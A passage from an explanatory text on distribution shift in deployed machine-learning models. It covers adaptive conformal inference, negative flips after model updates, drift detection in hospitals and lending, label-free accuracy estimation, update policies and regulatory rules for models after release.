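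3. For a new patient with a prediction of 12 days, give the range from 7 to 17 days.

The 90% guarantee requires the new patient and the past ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this condition, and if patients become harder to predict, more than 10% of stays will fall outside the range.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by changing the size of the sets after each outcome. Let α be the target rate of misses, such as 0.1, and α(t) the rate the method uses at step t to set the threshold. Let err(t) be 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it. The update is

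α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A hit raises α(t) by 0.0005 and makes the next set slightly smaller. Nine hits balance one miss, so α(t) stays level only when 10% of the sets miss.

This leads to a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. If α(t) falls below zero, the next set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and α(t) stops falling. If α(t) rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. So α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

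α(T+1) − α(1) = γ · Σ over t of (α − err(t))

If α(1) = 0.1, the absolute value of the left side is at most 0.905. The number of misses can therefore differ from 10% of T by at most 0.905 / 0.005 = 181. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 28.1%, but after 10,000 it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone. With a fixed α, coverage fell well below 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and also when the election results moved to a new time zone. The adaptive version kept coverage close to 90% in moving windows of 500 trading days or 300 counties. But its coverage varied much more when they measured volatility errors in absolute rather than relative terms, although the long-run guarantee was the same.

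### Why the long-run guarantee can leave a domain unprotected

Suppose one in ten cases is a night case, mixed in with day cases. If the prediction sets omit the correct answer in 5% of day cases and 55% of night cases, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. This matches the 10% target, so the method does not make the sets larger. A separate α(t) for each domain would fix this, but it requires knowing which domain each input comes from.

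A similar problem arises over time. After an abrupt change, the sets grow only as misses accumulate, so the first people affected get sets that are too small. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the sets fluctuate more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors to react sooner, but it still guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

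The coverage guarantee also doesn't require the sets to be informative. A system could reach 90% coverage without looking at the input by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes this objection in general form and adds that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2025) treat coverage and set size as joint goals because adaptive methods generally don't guarantee anything about size.

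The method also needs the right answer after every prediction, but a hospital predicting how long a patient will stay learns the answer only when the patient leaves. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a fixed delay of τ steps by running τ interleaved sequences of updates, each with its own α(t). The long-run guarantee still holds, but each sequence can have its own excess misses, so the total possible excess grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

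### Right answers that become wrong

The hospital update raised the number of right answers from 900 to 910. Suppose a comparison of the individual scans gives these counts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The 40 answers that went from right to wrong are *negative flips*, and the 50 that went from wrong to right are positive flips. The negative flip rate is 40 / 1,000 = 4%. Accuracy rises by only one point because the negative flips cancel 40 of the 50 positive ones. Measures of forgetting also compare overall accuracies, so they do not detect negative flips that positive ones offset.

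*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photo software that starts to mislabel pictures it used to get right. Users may see this as a step backward even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall. These errors, called negative flips, can also break other software that relies on the old answers.

Some flips occur even when the data and the network's design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would change 5.2% of answers from right to wrong without improving accuracy.

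To reduce negative flips, they added a term to the training loss that keeps the new network's scores z_new close to the old network's scores z_old:

L = L_new + Σ over images of (1 + 5 · c) · ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here c is 1 if the old network was right about the image and 0 if it was wrong. This method, *focal distillation*, preserves old outputs as learning without forgetting does, but it gives six times as much weight to images the old network got right as to those it got wrong. The table shows results for replacing an 18-layer network with another 18-layer network or with a 50-layer one.

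| New network | Old error (%) | New error (%) | Negative flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, ordinary training | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 18 layers, focal distillation | 30.24 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 50 layers, ordinary training | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 |
| 50 layers, focal distillation | 30.24 | 26.53 | 2.92 |

With ordinary training, the 50-layer network corrected 9.28% of answers and turned 4.89% from right to wrong. Focal distillation prevented about two points of these new mistakes, called negative flips, but also gave up 2.65 points of corrections, because the old network's mistakes still had some influence. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a new mistake is than an old one.

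Replacing each network with an ensemble of 16 reduced negative flips to about 1.7% and also lowered the error. This requires 16 times the computation, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

Yan and colleagues still found negative flips when they started the new network from the old one's weights, as domain-incremental learning does. Images that became negative flips tended to have high uncertainty beforehand, but so did many images that didn't flip, so confidence doesn't reliably predict which images will flip.

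An update can also make a model's correct answer easier to attack, even when the answer itself stays the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to inputs that the old model still classified correctly after small, deliberate changes but the new model does not. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this loss because both models classify the unaltered input correctly.

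Language models also have negative flips, as the OLMo2-7B update in the previous section showed. Testing for these flips requires current labels, because dropping an outdated answer isn't a negative flip.

### Does one version agree with itself?

A language model can also give different answers to the same question without any update. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

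The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so the failures reflect inconsistency more than a lack of ability. One try is a poor guide to consistency because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

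Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so these rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Visual perception in questions about images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

This inconsistency can inflate the count of negative flips, because a model that gets a question right only some of the time may, by chance, answer it correctly before an update and wrongly afterward. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for these chance flips. If 3% of its right answers become wrong on the second run and 5% become wrong after the update, the update probably caused only about two percentage points of the loss.

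## How do operators detect drift and decide when to update?

A model's operator, such as a hospital or bank, sees new inputs at once but may wait weeks or years to learn the correct answers. The operator therefore has to judge from incomplete evidence whether the model still works, then decide whether to leave it alone, recalibrate it, retrain it or switch it off.

### Why a hospital turned off its sepsis alert

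Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who may have it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off because it produced too many false alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

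This case combines covariate shift with concept shift. The mix of patients changed, and fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis because a new virus could also cause fever.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. Over six weeks, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

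These counts don't show that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. The missing patients can explain only part of the rise, because even if none of them would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be just 14%. The rest of the rise must come from patients who were sicker or different, but Wong and colleagues didn't check how many of them had sepsis.

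A before-and-after comparison can't separate causes that change at the same time. To isolate the effect of the virus, researchers would need sepsis diagnoses from the same weeks for similar patients with and without it. The counts also can't show whether turning off the alerts helped patients or delayed the treatment of real cases.

### Slow drift in clinical predictions

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven kinds of model on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate stayed small for the random forest and the neural network but grew larger for the regression models.

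Over the same period, the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If that fall were pure label shift, Bayes' theorem would give the correction, which multiplies every patient's odds by

(0.062 / 0.938) / (0.077 / 0.923) ≈ 0.79

A predicted risk of 20% would become 16.5%. This changes every prediction but not their order, so a model can still rank patients well while its predicted risks drift.

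Davis and colleagues also found changes in how the inputs related to the outcome that coincided with differences in drift between model types. So label shift wasn't the only cause, and the simple correction for it wouldn't have been enough.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a clearer case of a changed rule. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, deaths in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8% of operations, even though patients became older and their average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Label shift alone would have lowered the average prediction, because fewer patients would have resembled those who die. Better anaesthesia and care are a plausible reason for the fall in deaths, but the records can't prove it.

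*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the clinical effect of model ageing with 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom have sepsis. A model trained on patients from 2008–2010 missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms among patients from 2017–2019 than among patients from 2008–2010.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in use at one large healthcare organisation, none of which changed during the study. Calibration often drifted before ranking got detectably worse. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. This association doesn't establish that late data caused the decline, since a reorganised ward could both delay test results and change treatment.

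### When predictions change the outcome

A useful model's predictions can look wrong because people acted on them. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of kidney injury, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of the injuries. Only 20 patients are injured, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by 20 points. If the hospital retrains it on these records, it may learn to predict a lower risk for such patients, and doctors may then stop treating them.

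ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which models in use could impair their own performance and that of other models. To estimate patients' risk without the model's influence, a hospital would need comparable patients whose care didn't depend on the prediction, but withholding a helpful warning may be unethical. The hospital can at least record which patients were treated because of an alert.

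### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test asks how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the statistic

Z = maximum over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z. If 50% of last year's patients were 60 or younger and 65% of this year's are, Z is at least 0.15.

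With n cases in each sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). This threshold is 27 percentage points for 50 cases, 6 points for 1,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000. The test can therefore miss a large shift at a small hospital, and it will detect shifts too small to matter at a big lender.

Testing an image's pixels directly for drift is weak because there are thousands of them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to summarise images before testing them. The best was to run the existing classifier on samples of old and new images and compare the probabilities it gave to each label. This requires one test per label, so with ten labels, each test must use a significance level of 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 to keep the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5%.

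This method detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Twenty images were enough to detect just over half of the large shifts, but the small ones took 10,000.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An operator who tests a separate batch every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 alarms a year even if nothing changes. A stricter level reduces false alarms but delays detection of real shifts.

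Operators can also miss a shift if the time window they test is too long. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) ran past records from seven Toronto hospitals through a model that predicts death within two weeks. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but found one in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows.

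### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A significant test result means that the inputs have changed, but the model may still handle the new ones well. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects from the other side. Their test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop.

One study found a shift even between the standard training and test images of MNIST, which most researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The handwritten sixes lean slightly further right in the training set. The difference was too large to be chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but it didn't harm the classifier's performance.

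Their check for harm has three steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.
2. Ask people to label the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new.
3. Measure the original model's accuracy on those inputs.

This takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample would. But because it concentrates on the most unusual inputs, it may exaggerate how much the model's overall accuracy has fallen.

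The Toronto study shows that intuition poorly predicts which changes will cause a detectable shift. An upgrade to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage caused none, but changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause one. For patients with respiratory disease, those changes came with a fall of 0.12 in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

### Why inputs can't reveal concept shift

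Suppose a bank receives applications with the same mix of incomes and debts in two successive years, but 10% of borrowers default in the first year and 20% in the second, after a recession. Tests on the inputs can't detect this change, because the input distribution is the same in both years. Tests on the model's outputs can't detect it either, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

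Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, as it did in the pandemic, so an input test may still raise an alarm. But the operator can't tell from the alarm whether the rule P(y|x) has changed.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves a general version of this limit. Even if we know the old data and the new inputs completely, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions leave a single possible rule P(y|x) for that data. If they allow two rules that disagree on some input, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each.

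A medical test shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose half of 1,000 people are ill, and the test detects 90% of ill people and clears 70% of healthy ones. It gives 600 positive results. In a new group of 1,000, it gives only 360. There are at least two explanations:

- *Label shift.* The test works as before, but only 100 people are ill. It is right about 90 ill people and 630 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 72%.
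- *Covariate shift.* Each result means what it did before, so 75% of positive results and 87.5% of negative ones are right. Its accuracy is 83%.

Both explanations predict exactly the same 360 positive results. Under concept shift, the accuracy could be anything.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If an operator is willing to make an assumption, it can still produce an estimate. The simplest one is the model's average confidence, but confidence tends to be too high on shifted data. Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) instead:

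1. Measure accuracy on labelled validation data from the old domain, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count how many new examples exceed 0.7. If 78% do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

The version that worked best replaces the top probability with a score based on all the probabilities. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. The middle method trains two networks and estimates the error rate as how often they disagree.

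| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects, with new subtypes in each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC's estimates were the most accurate in every row, but an average error of 18 points on new subtypes is too large for most uses. An operator would need labels to tell whether its data resemble the second row or the last. If only the labeling rule shifts, the inputs and confidence scores do not change, so ATC's estimate stays at the old accuracy.

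### Waiting for labels

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only general way to detect concept shift, but it requires enough labelled cases. With 400 cases and a true error rate of 10%, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 3 points either way, so a rise to 12% could go unnoticed. With 2,500 cases, the margin is about 1.2 points.

Calibration is harder to measure for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At a kidney injury rate of 6.2%, even 100 cases would require about 1,600 patients.

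Labels can also arrive late. Deaths within two weeks become known quickly, but a loan may default a year or more after the bank grants it. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Kopanitsa recommends also watching signals that need no labels, such as missing inputs and delays. These can help detect a broken data feed, but they can't replace a check on outcomes.

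Many operators have no system for detecting drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring of radiology models often depends on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports.

### Matching the response to the cause

Some shifts can be fixed without retraining. Finlayson and colleagues list common causes of shift in hospitals and a response to each. If a disease becomes rarer, recalibration may be enough. If doctors redefine a disorder, the model will probably need retraining or a redesign. If an update to the records system changes what a column means, correcting the mapping from that column to the model's inputs may solve the problem. For seasonal illness, they suggest using different models at different times of year, which works because the date identifies the domain.

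Davis and colleagues recommend responding to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. In the Toronto simulation, updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training for too long on the recent data caused catastrophic forgetting, so even a well-timed update can reduce performance on earlier data.

Subasri and colleagues report that these updates raised AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Yet they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main groups of patients in their 2019–2020 test data. An improvement is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. They also seem to have tuned the updating rule on the same period they used to evaluate it.

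### A rule for updating a credit model

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested update policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Their model predicts default from ten inputs, such as income and credit score. They trained it on loans from before 2010, then evaluated it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

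They describe the model's *reliability state* in year t by two numbers, R(t) = (A(t), C(t)). A is the AUC, the measure of ranking quality, and C is the expected calibration error. *Volatility* is the average yearly change in the two numbers, added together:

V = 1/(T − 1) · Σ from t = 2 to T of (|A(t) − A(t−1)| + |C(t) − C(t−1)|)

If AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.03, that year adds 0.03 to the volatility sum, and an improvement of the same size would add the same amount. A model that is equally bad every year has zero volatility, so low volatility is desirable only in a good model. A second measure, downside volatility, counts only the years in which reliability gets worse.

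The update rule also uses a drift score D, which measures how far the year's inputs differ from those of recent years. D is the average of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for numerical inputs and a similar distance for categorical inputs. Two thresholds divide D into low, moderate and severe drift. Two other thresholds define when calibration or ranking has failed.

| Drift in inputs | Reliability | Action |
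|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Nothing |
| Moderate | Calibration has failed | Recalibrate |
| Moderate | Calibration is acceptable | Nothing |
| Severe | Calibration or ranking has failed | Retrain, then recalibrate |
| Severe | Both are acceptable | Retrain |

Recalibration uses the previous year's outcomes to fit a rising step function that turns the model's scores into probabilities. Retraining uses the latest three years of loans. Rahman and Tabassum assign a cost of 1 to recalibration, 5 to retraining and 6 to both.

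| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0.0195 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 0.0240 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 0.0138 | 45 |
| Update rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 0.0166 | 12 |

The rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It had the lowest volatility and cost 73% less than yearly retraining, but its AUC was two points lower. It kept about 62% of the improvement that yearly retraining achieved over never updating. Its calibration error was only slightly lower than that of the model that was never updated.

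Recalibrating every year improved calibration on average but made it less stable. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration overcorrected for the previous year's noise.

### How strong is the case for the rule?

The 7% difference in volatility between the rule and yearly retraining is based on eight year-to-year changes in one dataset. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.026–0.069 for the rule and 0.028–0.066 for yearly retraining). The intervals are also doubtful, because the method draws years at random and so places distant years side by side. The never-updated model's actual volatility of 0.0321 falls below its interval of 0.033–0.078.

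A bigger problem is that Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds and reported their results on the same years. They derived the candidates from drift and reliability in 2010–2018, compared 23 distinct sequences of updates on those years, and picked one with low volatility and a moderate cost. A bank in 2010 wouldn't have had the data to choose thresholds this way. The paper also says that thresholds came from loans before 2010, which doesn't fit this procedure. A fair test would set the thresholds using the early years and evaluate them on later ones.

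The reported cost of 12 is also inconsistent with the stated prices, by which one retraining and two recalibrations cost 7. The difference of 5 is the price of one retraining, so the total may include the initial training, which was not charged to the never-updated model. A cost of 7 would make the saving 84%. Both savings figures depend on the assumed prices, which leave out losses from bad loans. For a large lender, two points of AUC could be worth far more than the cost of a few retrainings.

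Aiming for low volatility can lead operators to choose a rule with worse calibration. A version of the rule that recalibrated once instead of twice had the same AUC to three decimal places and a lower average calibration error (0.026 against 0.032). Rahman and Tabassum chose the version that recalibrated twice because its volatility was lower, but most borrowers and lenders would presumably prefer the more accurate probabilities.

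The rule also does nothing about concept shift if the inputs barely change, even when outcomes show that calibration has collapsed. When input drift is severe but harmless, it retrains a model that is working well. A safer rule would treat failed calibration or ranking as a reason to act regardless of input drift, and would treat input drift as a reason to collect labels sooner.

Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge that they assumed every outcome was known by the end of the year, although defaults take longer to appear. With realistic delays, both the rule and yearly retraining would have to use older data. The study illustrates how to compare update policies, but it doesn't establish that this rule would beat yearly retraining at another lender, or even at this one in later years.

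### What regulators allow after release

A medical regulator traditionally approves one fixed version of a device. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* describes this approach as one-time validation followed by periodic surveillance and argues that it fits poorly with models whose performance drifts. An update can repair such a model, but patients then receive a version the regulator hasn't examined.

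The US solution is the *predetermined change control plan*. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration can approve such a plan along with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol.

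A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a sepsis model each year on recent patients if the new version passes tests of accuracy and calibration. The manufacturer has to specify the tests in advance, so it cannot choose thresholds after seeing the results. But a plan covers only the changes it describes, and few plans written in 2019 would have accounted for the pandemic.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation already makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance after a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also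 limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become training data. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider specified in the original one. Neither Article 15 nor Article 72 sets a numerical limit on drift, so providers have to decide how large a decline in performance calls for action.

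As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so providers need to check which dates are in force.
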